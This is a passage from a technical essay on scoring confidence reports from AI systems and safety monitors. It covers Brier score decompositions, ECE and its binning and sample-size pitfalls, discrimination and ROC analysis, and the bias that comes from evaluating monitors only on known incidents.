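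The next step is to check whether the gaps could be due to chance. If the reports of 0.9 were perfectly calibrated, the share correct among 500 such answers would fall between about 0.874 and 0.926 in 95% of samples. The observed share, 0.78, is far below that range. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call such a range around the diagonal a *consistency band*. A confidence band instead surrounds the observed frequencies and shows the uncertainty in each.

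The histogram of forecasts goes under the diagram, here with bars of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It shows the share of cases at each point. A point far from the diagonal matters little if the system almost never uses that forecast value, and its position may be mostly noise.

A horizontal line at the base rate, here 0.70, is also useful. If every point lay on it, answers marked 0.9 would be correct no more often than answers marked 0.3, and the reports would carry no information.

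### Splitting the Brier score

The distances from the points to these two lines determine how far the Brier score is from that of a constant forecast. Allan Murphy published the decomposition in 1973, and Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives a plain account of it. Write r for the frequency of the event at a given forecast value, and b for the base rate. For any case at that value:

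f − x = (f − r) + (r − x)

Square both sides and average over the cases at that value. The cross term disappears because r − x averages to zero, which leaves:

mean of (f − x)² = (f − r)² + r(1 − r)

The second part is the variance of an outcome that occurs with frequency r, and no single forecast for that group can reduce it. For the answers marked 0.9, the two parts are 0.0144 and 0.1716, which add up to the group's mean squared error of 0.186.

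Now average over all the forecast values, weighting each by p(f). The total variance of the outcomes, b(1 − b), equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group frequencies around the base rate. Therefore:

Σ p(f) r(1 − r) = b(1 − b) − Σ p(f)(r − b)²

Substituting this gives the full decomposition:

Brier score = Σ p(f)(f − r)² − Σ p(f)(r − b)² + b(1 − b)

The three terms are reliability error, resolution and *uncertainty*. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every set of forecasts about the same outcomes. The running example works out as follows.

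| Forecast f | p(f) | Frequency r | Reliability error: p(f)(f − r)² | Resolution: p(f)(r − b)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | .200 | .500 | .0080 | .0080 |
| 0.7 | .300 | .700 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | .500 | .780 | .0072 | .0032 |
| Total | 1.000 | .700 | .0152 | .0112 |

Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and 0.0152 − 0.0112 + 0.21 = 0.214, the Brier score found earlier.

A forecast value improves the score, relative to always forecasting the base rate, if its point lies closer to the diagonal than to the base-rate line. At 0.3 the two distances are equal, so those reports neither improve nor worsen the score. At 0.9 the point is 0.12 from the diagonal and 0.08 from the base-rate line, so the model's most confident answers account for the whole 0.004 by which its score is worse than a constant forecast's.

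### The forecaster who always says 0.70

A second system could assign a confidence of 0.70 to each of the same 1,000 answers, exactly 70% of which are correct. Its ECE would be 0, compared with the first model's 0.10. Its reliability error and resolution would also be 0, leaving a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the first model's 0.214. But its confidence would not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

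The first model has useful information but reports it on the wrong scale. Recalibration fixes that by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed at that value: 0.3 becomes 0.50, 0.7 stays the same and 0.9 becomes 0.78. The reliability error disappears, and the Brier score falls to 0.21 − 0.0112, or about 0.199, which is better than the constant. No relabelling can improve the constant forecaster, because it gives every answer the same label. (On new answers the first model would gain slightly less, since the observed frequencies contain some noise.)

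Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, defines reliability error and resolution another way, as differences between the scores of three forecasts: the issued forecast, the recalibrated forecast and the constant base rate. Reliability error is the issued forecast's score minus the recalibrated forecast's score, 0.214 − 0.199. Resolution is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated forecast's score, 0.21 − 0.199. The same subtractions work for other scores, such as the logarithmic score.

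A single badly calibrated forecast value can outweigh a forecaster's resolution in the overall score. In a simulation from Siegert's 2013 paper, the true chance of an event is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55. The forecaster reports the true chance every time, except that 0.55 becomes 1. The resulting reliability error is about 0.034, which exceeds the resolution of 0.029, so always forecasting 0.30 would score better. Relabeling "1" as "0.55" would remove the reliability error and leave the resolution unchanged.

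*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) describes a limit of recalibration by splitting the remaining error again. Suppose half the cases have a 90% chance of the event, half have a 10% chance, and a forecaster who could tell them apart says 0.5 every time. The Brier score is 0.25, with no reliability error. Of this, 0.16 comes from information the forecaster had but did not report, and 0.09 is uncertainty that would remain even after using that information. Recalibration cannot recover the 0.16. Recovering it would require forecasts that retain more of the information available to the system.

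### ECE and resolution in published comparisons

The constant forecaster is an extreme case, but real confidence scores can come close to it. In their Qwen audit, Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on the 842 test questions that had all three. The signals were the model's stated confidence, using the five verbal labels; the output of a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state; and the agreement among ten sampled answers. Each signal had already been recalibrated separately for each combination of model and question set.

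| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | .037 | .002 | .032 | .171 |
| Probe | .050 | .002 | .052 | .152 |
| Agreement among samples | .070 | .008 | .064 | .147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score. Agreement has almost twice the ECE, but its resolution is twice as high, and resolution has far more effect on the Brier score. The base rate was 28%, and in nine of the ten combinations the recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5.

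Recalibration would give even a useless signal an ECE near zero, by mapping it to the accuracy of each combination. After pooling, such a signal would still show some resolution, because combinations of different difficulty would receive different forecasts. Part of the 0.032 for stated confidence may come from these differences in difficulty.

A second comparison used scores that had not been recalibrated. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, studied a system that acts on answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. They graded 10,705 answers from a 2-billion-parameter model, which was right 81% of the time. Their method uses a linear classifier, called a "head", to predict from the model's final internal state whether the answer is correct. They compared it with the average probability of the answer's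 words, the same model acting as judge in a separate call, and a self-score that the model wrote alongside its answer.

| Confidence score | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | .22 | .07 | .064 | .16 | .09 |
| Word probability | .11 | .029 | .051 | .134 | .10 |
| Model as judge | .07 | .018 | .029 | .15 | .13 |
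| Self-score | .07 | .006 | .012 | .15 | .15 |
| Constant base rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | .16 | .16 |

The head has five times the resolution of the self-score and an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.57 for the self-score. However, its ECE is three times as high, so it would rank below the self-score on ECE alone. Its Brier score equals the constant forecaster's because its reliability error cancels its resolution.

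The methods section explains most of the head's miscalibration. About three quarters of the training answers were correct, and Alves and Vermeersch balanced the classes by giving each correct answer about a third of the weight of a wrong one. A classifier trained this way learns odds about a third of the true ones. An answer with a 75% chance of being correct has odds of 3 to 1, so the ideal fit under these weights would give it even odds, or 0.50. An answer with a 90% chance would get 0.75.

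The grading rule caused much of the remaining error. Training questions had one reference answer each, while test questions averaged 1.7, so the test grader accepted more answers. When the researchers graded the test answers against a single reference, accuracy fell from 81% to 74%, and the head's reliability error fell by about half, to 0.03.

Both faults push the scores in one direction, so they are easy to correct. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds of each score by one number and adds another, with both numbers fitted to graded answers. It cut the head's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09, the best of all the methods. The self-score's Brier score stayed at 0.15 because it had little reliability error to remove.

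The study tested only one small model, and more than 98% of the answers came from a single reading-comprehension dataset. The AI consultancy that funded the study also employs the researchers. A larger model might give itself much better scores, but the arithmetic does not depend on these details. The ECE ranking depended on the choice of training weights and grading rule, and fitting two numbers was enough to overturn it.

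ECE does not always favour the less informative score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with a probe on two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The probe reads the model's internal state between the reasoning and the answer. It was trained on TriviaQA questions, then tested on new TriviaQA questions and on three other question sets. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

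| Question set | Accuracy | Reliability error: stated | Reliability error: probe | Resolution: stated | Resolution: probe | Brier: stated | Brier: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | .052 | .001 | .059 | .116 | .184 | .081 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | .297 | .000 | .040 | .098 | .455 | .097 |
| NQ-open | 44% | .207 | .009 | .023 | .077 | .416 | .177 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | .480 | .019 | .001 | .004 | .532 | .076 |

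Here the probe has better calibration and better resolution in every row, so choosing by ECE gives the right system. The stated confidence fails differently from the self-score in the gating study. On TriviaQA it has a substantial resolution of 0.059, but the calibration penalty from its overconfidence is almost as large.

The decomposition of the last row, SimpleQA-Verified, shows that the probe improved the scores by no longer assigning high confidence to questions the model nearly always gets wrong. It could hardly identify the few correct answers. The probe cut ECE from 0.661 to 0.075 and the Brier score from 0.532 to 0.076, but its resolution was just 0.004. Because so few answers are correct, uncertainty is only about 0.061, so a constant forecast at the true base rate would have had a better Brier score than the probe.

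### When calibration is what the user needs

A defender of ECE can reply that it is meant to measure whether people can take a reported number at face value, not resolution. That is a reasonable aim, since someone who reads "90% sure" on a screen has no recalibration table to consult. Lane gives three reasons to measure calibration separately: assurance in safety-critical work, user trust, and combining the outputs of several systems, which goes wrong if one system's 0.9 means something different from another's.

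A simple decision shows how much this can matter. Suppose a user is scored as in the Qwen audit's answer-or-pass scheme: 1 point for acting on a correct answer, a loss for acting on a wrong one, and 0 for ignoring an answer. With the audit's loss of 2 points, the user breaks even on an answer that has a two-thirds chance of being correct. A loss of 4 raises that chance to 0.8. The table gives the total points over the 1,000 answers for a user who takes each report at face value.

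| Loss for a wrong answer | First model as issued | First model recalibrated | Always 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +200 | +200 | +100 |
| 4 | −50 | 0 | 0 |

With a loss of 2, the model's miscalibration does no harm, and the user gains twice as much as with the constant forecast because the model picks out 200 weak answers. With a loss of 4, the user acts on the 500 answers marked 0.9, of which only 78% are correct, and ends up worse off than if they had ignored the model. The constant forecaster does no harm in that case because a calibrated forecast of 0.70 is too low to justify acting.

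The defence therefore justifies measuring calibration, particularly where nobody will recalibrate the reports before people use them, but not choosing between systems on ECE alone. If graded answers from the intended use are available, recalibration takes little work, while adding resolution usually means building a different score. Reliability error measures much the same fault as ECE, but it squares the gaps, so it gives more weight to large ones. ECE has the advantage of being in probability units.

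### Few forecast values mean few thresholds

The histogram also shows where a user can set a threshold. In the running example there are only three choices: accept the 500 answers marked 0.9, which are 78% correct; the 800 marked 0.7 or higher, which are 75% correct; or all of them, which are 70% correct. A user who wants to accept the best 650 answers would have to split a tied group at random, and no threshold gives 80% accuracy. Recalibration changes the labels on the three groups but not which answers are in them.

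In the gating study, the self-score took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers, and the judge took 13. With a target of 95% accuracy among accepted answers, the head could accept 62% of all answers. The judge could accept 0.5%, whether the target was 90%, 95% or 97%. No threshold on the self-score met any of these targets.

In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) found this clustering in most of the models they tested. They asked nine models yes-or-no questions from three benchmarks, which gave 25 usable pairs of model and benchmark. The pairs had between 1 and 13 levels of stated confidence at which to accept a prediction, with a median of 6. In the median pair, 58% of cases shared one level.

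A model that reports only a few distinct scores can still be informative. GPT-4o mini used only two on one benchmark but ranked the cases very well. A continuous range of scores also does not guarantee useful thresholds. The gating study also tested a small model built to return probabilities for yes-or-no questions. Its scores were spread out and its reliability error was only 0.005, but it could accept just 0.2% of answers at the 95% target because too many of its highest-scoring answers were wrong.

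When Sun and colleagues asked for confidence to three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six pairs they tried. Combining the answers to ten sub-questions raised the median number of levels to 228, but it improved the ranking in only 4 of 25 pairs and needed ten times as many calls. Adding random noise to the stated confidence, which creates new levels without adding information, left the share of acceptable cases unchanged in 17 of 18 pairs. A wide, smooth histogram of confidence is useful only if the event frequency changes along it.

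### Resolution ignores direction

Resolution squares each frequency's distance from the base rate, so it doesn't show whether the frequency is above or below that rate. Suppose an engineer misreads the first model's output as the probability that an answer is wrong, and subtracts every report from 1. The answers marked 0.9, of which 78% are correct, now have a confidence of 0.1. The groups contain the same answers as before, so resolution is still 0.0112. Reliability error rises from 0.0152 to 0.2872, and the Brier score becomes 0.486.

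The unchanged resolution is correct in one sense, since anyone who noticed the mistake could reverse the scale and recover all the information. But a user who accepts answers above a threshold would accept the worst ones first. An evaluator should therefore also check that the points in the diagram rise from left to right. AUROC also shows the reversal, falling from 0.624 to 0.376 here.

Smaller dips in the middle of the diagram are more common than a full reversal. If answers marked 0.6 are correct more often than answers marked 0.7, the formula counts the difference as resolution even if it is due to chance.

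### How the choice of bins changes the result

The decomposition is exact when each group contains only one forecast value. Bins that mix values change the estimate of every term except uncertainty, as the running example shows.

| Grouping | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Sum of the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group per forecast value | .10 | .0152 | .0112 | .2140 |
| Two bins, split at 0.5 | .10 | .0125 | .0100 | .2125 |
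| A single bin | .02 | .0004 | 0 | .2104 |

With a single bin, underconfidence at 0.3 offsets overconfidence at 0.9, and ECE drops from 0.10 to 0.02. Merging bins cannot raise ECE on the same data, so coarse bins tend to make the system look better calibrated than it is.

The sums in the last column no longer match the true Brier score of 0.2140. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derived the missing terms. Writing f̄ and r for the mean forecast and event frequency in a case's bin, they are:

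within-bin variance = (1/N) Σ (f − f̄)²

within-bin covariance = (2/N) Σ (f − f̄)(x − r)

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

The variance term raises the Brier score when forecasts in the same bin differ, and the covariance term lowers it if those differences follow the outcomes. For the two-bin grouping the terms are 0.0075 and 0.0060, and their difference is the missing 0.0015. In 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, Stephenson and colleagues found that the usual three terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25% with few bins.

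They suggest folding both terms into a "generalized resolution", which in their data changed much less with the number of bins than ordinary resolution did. This does not hold for every set of forecasts. In the running example, generalized resolution falls further than ordinary resolution when all the forecasts are put in a single bin, from 0.0112 to −0.0036, because it absorbs the miscalibration that the wide bin hides.

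These effects are visible in the AI studies. For stated confidence in the Qwen audit, the three terms add up to 0.172, while the Brier score is 0.171. Xi and colleagues report discrepancies of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence. These differences hardly matter next to resolutions of 0.03 and 0.06, but ECE can be more sensitive to binning. With 15 bins, the Qwen probe's ECE was 0.050, against 0.037 for stated confidence. With 10 bins, the figures were 0.034 and 0.033, so most of the apparent advantage of stated confidence came from the choice of bins.

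The simplest solution for stated confidence is to give each distinct value its own group, as long as most groups have enough cases. Continuous scores from probes and monitors need bins or a smoother method.

### Small samples exaggerate miscalibration

Using more groups reduces the within-bin terms but leaves fewer cases in each group, so the observed frequencies tend to differ more from the true ones by chance. The formula squares the gaps, so chance differences in either direction add to the reliability error. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually have a positive reliability error in a finite sample. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard method overestimates reliability error, underestimates uncertainty, and can err in either direction when estimating resolution. They also prove that no decomposition is completely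 unbiased, and propose one with smaller biases.

For a group of n cases with observed frequency r, the correction uses the quantity r(1 − r) × n/(n − 1). Let C be the sum of these quantities over all groups with at least two cases, divided by the total number of cases N. Then:

corrected reliability error = reliability error − C

corrected resolution = resolution − C + b(1 − b)/(N − 1)

corrected uncertainty = uncertainty + b(1 − b)/(N − 1)

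The corrections cancel in the total, so the Brier score stays the same. For the 1,000 answers in the running example, C is only 0.0006. With 100 answers in the same proportions, C would be 0.0066. The corrected reliability error would be 0.0086 instead of 0.0152, and the corrected resolution 0.0068 instead of 0.0112. Chance alone tends to produce roughly two fifths of the reliability error measured in that smaller sample.

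In Siegert's simulation, with 250 forecasts per trial, the correction changed the average error in the resolution from +0.0032 to −0.0003 and hardly increased its variance. Corrected values can be negative, which is impossible for the true quantities. A slightly negative reliability error is best read as no detectable miscalibration.

ECE has the same problem, and it is worst for well-calibrated systems. On 10,000 TriviaQA answers, the probe that Xi and colleagues tested had an ECE of 0.015. In ten samples of 500 answers from the same pool, its ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053. A reader who compared one of those samples with another system's result on 10,000 answers could easily rank the two systems in the wrong order. ECE values are comparable only if the sample sizes and bins are similar, or if the evaluator also reports the ECE that a perfectly calibrated system would get by chance.

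### Reliability diagrams without chosen bins

The instability can be severe in a small dataset. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. Their alternative, the CORP method, determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that the event does not become less frequent as the forecast rises, and uses *isotonic regression*, which fits the non-decreasing curve closest to the outcomes.

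The algorithm sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and computes the event frequency at each value. Wherever a frequency is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two groups and uses their combined frequency, repeating until no decreases remain. For example, the frequencies at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 might be 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.80, with 10 cases in each of the middle two groups. Because the frequency drops from 0.50 to 0.30, those groups merge into one with a frequency of 0.40. On the diagram, the merged group appears as a flat segment, which works like a bin. Long flat segments mean that the system's forecasts vary over a range in which the event frequency does not.

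The fitted curve gives the recalibrated forecasts. Subtracting scores then gives a decomposition with miscalibration and discrimination terms in place of reliability error and resolution. The decomposition is exact even for continuous forecasts, and neither term can be negative. If the frequencies already rise from left to right, the terms equal Murphy's, so in the running example miscalibration is 0.0152 and discrimination is 0.0112. Unlike Murphy's decomposition, this one takes direction into account. For the model with the reversed scale, the algorithm pools all the forecasts into one group at 0.70, which makes discrimination zero and miscalibration 0.276.

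At Niamey, the uncertainty was 0.244. The ensemble forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts scored 0.266, worse than a constant forecast, with miscalibration of 0.066 and discrimination of 0.044. Statistical correction of the same ensemble lowered its score to 0.232. Miscalibration fell to 0.018, but discrimination also fell, to 0.030. The corrected forecasts therefore separated wet days from dry ones less well, which the total score does not show. With 86 days, though, a difference of 0.014 in discrimination is weak evidence.

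The CORP method removes the choice of bins, but small samples remain a problem. It fits the curve to the same outcomes it uses for scoring, so the recalibrated forecasts can never score worse than the originals. Even a forecaster whose probabilities were all exactly right would therefore usually show some miscalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues provide consistency bands that help show whether a departure from the diagonal is larger than chance would produce. The bands assume independent cases, so for agent data the evaluator should again resample whole tasks.

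## Reading the table by outcome: likelihoods and base rate

The likelihood-base-rate factorization sorts cases by outcome, which is the more direct way to find out whether a model's confidence drops when it makes a mistake. A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence drops on mistakes.

### The discrimination diagram

A *discrimination diagram* plots the two likelihoods, p(f|x=1) and p(f|x=0), on the same axes. The horizontal axis shows the forecast, and the height of each curve is the share of cases with a given outcome that received that forecast. The table below gives the heights for the running example in its second and third columns and their likelihood ratio in the last.

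| Forecast f | Share of the 700 correct answers | Share of the 300 wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | .143 | .333 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | .300 | .300 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | .557 | .367 | 1.52 |
| Mean forecast | .754 | .640 | |

The two curves overlap heavily, and 0.9 is the most common report in both groups. Adding up the smaller of the two shares in each row gives an overlap of 0.81, where 0 means perfect discrimination, with the curves completely separate, and 1 means identical curves.

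The gap between the mean forecasts, 0.114, is a simpler measure of discrimination. Brown applied it to experimental forecasts of aircraft icing near large US cities. Outlooks made 12 to 18 hours ahead averaged 0.59 when icing occurred and 0.45 when it did not. Forecasts made 1 to 8 hours ahead averaged 0.66 and 0.37, a gap about twice as wide. But the outlooks were better calibrated. Icing followed short-term forecasts of 0.5 only about a quarter of the time. A comparison based on calibration alone would have favored the outlooks, although the short-term forecasts improved more on a constant base-rate forecast (by 24% in Brier score, against 17%).

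### What a high score is worth as evidence

The likelihood ratio multiplies the base-rate odds, so it measures how much a report should change our view of an answer. In the running example, a report of 0.9 raises the odds that the answer is correct by about half, a report of 0.3 cuts them by more than half, and a report of 0.7 leaves them unchanged. The report of 0.3 is the strongest evidence of the three, though users would probably focus more on the report of 0.9.

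The frequencies p(x|f) depend on both this evidence and the difficulty of the task. On easy questions, even an uninformative score comes with a high success rate. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) gives the counts needed to separate the two. Four AI systems answered 237 questions, and confidence scores of 8 or more counted as high.

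| System | Correct answers with high confidence | Wrong answers with high confidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 165 of 166 | 67 of 71 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 204 of 205 | 30 of 32 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 199 of 202 | 33 of 35 | 1.04 |
| Sider Fusion | 146 of 151 | 76 of 86 | 1.09 |

GPT-4o answered 70.0% of all the questions correctly, and 71.1% of those on which it reported high confidence. Its confidence differed significantly between correct and wrong answers (P = .03), but the difference would hardly help anyone decide which answers to check. Low confidence was much better evidence of an error, since four of the five low-confidence answers were wrong. But it was so rare that 67 of the 71 errors were not marked by it.

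### What systems report when they are wrong

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested whether models from six AI labs sound less sure when they are mistaken, using a question-answering task with buried evidence. Of the 167 wrong answers with a numeric confidence, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more out of 100, and only 15 were below 50.

Those counts cover only the wrong answers, so they limit the likelihood ratio but do not determine it. Even if every correct answer had a confidence of 80 or more, the ratio for a report in that range would be only 1/0.72, or about 1.39. Well-calibrated forecasts can also have a high average confidence on wrong answers, so a high average does not prove miscalibration. In the running example, recalibration would raise that average from 0.64 to 0.66.

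*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of AI agents on questions about land change in satellite images, reports both groups for current models. Five of those models are shown below.

| Model | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | .71 | .52 | .19 | .84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | .72 | .57 | .15 | .79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | .87 | .78 | .09 | .78 |
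| GPT-6 Luna | .74 | .60 | .14 | .67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .94 | .90 | .04 | .67 |

The same confidence can mean different things from different models. A confidence of 0.75 is above Opus 5.5's average for correct answers but below GPT-6 Astra's average for wrong ones, so it is probably evidence that Opus 5.5 is right but that GPT-6 Astra is wrong. The gap between a model's average confidence on right and wrong answers also depends on how much of the scale the model uses. GPT-6 Luna's gap is more than three times Gemini 3 Flash's, yet the two models' confidences rank right answers above wrong ones equally well.

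Older models' confidence differed much less between right and wrong answers on medical questions. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions. No model's mean confidence was more than 6 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, and for four models it was slightly lower. GPT-4o averaged 64.4% when right and 59.0% when wrong, with standard deviations of about 15 points in each group, so the two distributions must largely overlap. Better models may not explain the whole contrast with *EarthRecord*, because the tasks and the ways of asking for confidence also differ.

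Many evaluations still use their main table for calibration. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) ranks six models by their mean ECE across 20 medical specialties and puts the confidence scores for correct and wrong answers in a supplementary figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 0.060, followed by GPT-5 with 0.063. Claude's accuracy averaged 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points between specialties. A model that had the same accuracy in each specialty but always reported 88.6% confidence would therefore have had a mean ECE below 0.05, the best in the table. A discrimination diagram would show identical spikes for its correct and wrong answers.

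### From two distributions to the ROC curve

Many monitors feed a yes-or-no decision. The evaluator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every case that scores at or above it. The *hit rate*, or recall, is the share of events that it flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of non-events that it flags. Both come from p(f|x) and are commonly used to judge monitors. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, reports the hit rate on unsafe material, which it calls "power", and the false alarm rate on safe material. Meteorologists also use a false alarm *ratio*, the share of flags that are wrong. Unlike the false alarm rate, it belongs to the other factorization and depends on the base rate.

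The *ROC curve* plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from the highest forecast to the lowest. For confidence reports, an answer that the user accepts is a hit if it is correct and a false alarm if it is wrong.

| Answers accepted | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marked 0.9 | .557 | .367 | .190 |
| Marked 0.7 or higher | .857 | .667 | .190 |
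| All | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three straight lines join the four points. The slope of each line is the likelihood ratio of the group added by lowering the threshold: 1.52, then 1.00, then 0.43. The areas under the lines are 0.102, 0.212 and 0.310, which add up to the AUROC of 0.624. The base rate does not affect the curve, which would be identical with ten times as many wrong answers in the same proportions.

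The number of distinct forecasts affects the ROC area. If the model reported only "0.9" or "lower", the third point would disappear and AUROC would fall to 0.595. Brown therefore warns against comparing ROC areas measured this way between forecasts with different numbers of thresholds. A model that states its confidence in a few round numbers is at some disadvantage compared with a probe that gives a continuous score.

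AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. The detectors in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) identify harmful requests from a model's internal state. One detector, on a small Qwen2.5 model, had an AUROC of 0.975, but its highest-scoring harmless requests overlapped with the harmful ones, and at a 1% false alarm rate it caught only 65% of the harmful requests. A second detector on the same model had an AUROC of 0.988 and caught 83%. Their AUROCs are almost equal, but at the threshold that matters the first detector misses about twice as many harmful requests as the second. The discrimination diagram shows the overlap in the upper tail of the harmless scores. Whether even a 1% false alarm rate is tolerable depends on how rare harmful requests are.

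Comparing systems at one fixed score can mislead in another way. In their study of gated automation, Alves and Vermeersch counted how many correct and how many wrong answers scored above 0.5.

| Confidence score | Correct answers above 0.5 | Wrong answers above 0.5 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-score | 100% | 91% | .07 |
| Model as judge | 94% | 60% | .07 |
| Trained head | 76% | 18% | .22 |

The head has the worst ECE but accepts by far the fewest wrong answers. Some of that advantage comes from its scale, because its training weights lowered all its scores and so made 0.5 a stricter threshold. At a similar hit rate, which is a fairer comparison, the head is still better than the judge, but its advantage is smaller than in the table. Alves and Vermeersch also report that the head can accept 85.5% of all answers at 90% accuracy, which means it accepts about 95% of the correct answers and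 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 94% and 60% for the judge.

### Why calibration needs the base rate

Suppose a programming error divides every report in the running example by ten, so that the reports become 0.03, 0.07 and 0.09. Like any strictly increasing rescaling, this leaves the likelihood ratios, the ROC curve and AUROC unchanged. A model can therefore have an AUROC of 0.99 and still be terribly calibrated, and no measure computed from the ROC curve alone can detect the problem.

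The base rate supplies what is missing. If a report f is calibrated, then p(x=1|f) equals f, and the odds form of Bayes' rule gives the likelihood ratio that the report must have. With b for the base rate:

required likelihood ratio = [f/(1 − f)] / [b/(1 − b)]

| Forecast f | Required ratio at b = 0.70 | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.86 | 1.52 |

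To justify a report of 0.9, the model would have to give it for nearly four times as large a share of its correct answers as of its wrong ones, but the actual ratio is 1.5.

Kubo (2019), in *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?*, used this relation to derive a test of calibration from the *Peirce skill score*, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Both rates come from p(f|x), so the score alone contains no information about calibration. Lowering the threshold past a forecast value f adds p(f|x=1) to the hit rate and p(f|x=0) to the false alarm rate, so the score rises if the likelihood ratio at f is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. For calibrated forecasts, the formula above shows that the ratio is above 1 exactly when f is greater than b. The score therefore peaks when the threshold equals the base rate, and a system whose peak is clearly elsewhere cannot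 be calibrated.

The model with the programming error fails this test because its skill score is highest for thresholds between 0.03 and 0.09, far from the base rate of 0.70. The original model passes because its highest score, 0.190, holds for every threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.9, a range that includes the base rate. It is still miscalibrated, which illustrates Kubo's other result, that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for calibration. In one of Kubo's simulations, the score peaks at the base rate of 0.1, yet the event follows a forecast of 0.5 only about 26% of the time.

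Kubo also checked the condition on ten published models that forecast solar flares. Six had fairly good reliability diagrams, and their skill scores peaked at thresholds within 0.05 of the base rate. The other four had poor diagrams, and their scores peaked at thresholds between 0.15 and 0.39 away from it. Ten models is a small sample, and Kubo classed the diagrams as good or poor without a numerical cut-off. The test is still useful when a developer publishes the base rate and the hit and false alarm rates by threshold, but no reliability diagram.

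### The forecaster's dilemma

A simulation by Lerch and colleagues showed that judging forecasts only on the cases where the event happened rewards forecasters who always predict it. They call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. One of their examples is the trial of Italian seismologists for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. A court convicted six scientists in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them three years later.

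An AI developer can create the same incentive by testing monitors on a library of known incidents. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful. One monitor gives 0.60 to 20 transcripts, of which 12 are harmful. It gives 0.01 to the other 980, of which 8 are harmful. These scores are very nearly calibrated. An engineer makes a second version by changing 0.60 to 0.95 and 0.01 to 0.50. A third monitor gives every transcript a score of 1.

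| Monitor | Brier score on the 20 incidents | Brier score on all 1,000 transcripts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .49 | .013 | .80 |
| Original with raised scores | .10 | .252 | .80 |
| Always 1 | 0 | .980 | .50 |

Scoring the three monitors on incidents alone ranks them in exactly the wrong order. Raising the scores left the AUROC unchanged, so it added no information, but it cut the Brier score on incidents by about four fifths.

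Weather forecasters face the same temptation. *Common Verification Methods*, a chapter of a guide to weather verification, describes 701 temperature forecasts for Atlantic Canada that missed several extremely cold days. Forecasting 10°C lower every time would have caught all but one of those days. It would also have produced many more false alarms, which you would not see by checking only the cold days.

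A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters who believe an event has probability p get their best expected score by reporting p. The Brier score is proper when it is averaged over all cases. On incidents alone, it becomes the average of (1 − f)², which is lowest at f = 1 whatever the forecaster believes.

Keeping the harmless cases but giving the incidents extra weight does not solve the problem. If each incident counts w times, the report with the best expected score is:

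best report = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

In the example, giving each incident a weight of 49 would make the 20 incidents count as much as the 980 harmless transcripts. A monitor would then get its best score by reporting 50% for a transcript with a 2% chance of being harmful. Lerch and colleagues show that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper, for forecasts of any quantity. Class weights in training have the same effect, as they did for the trained head.

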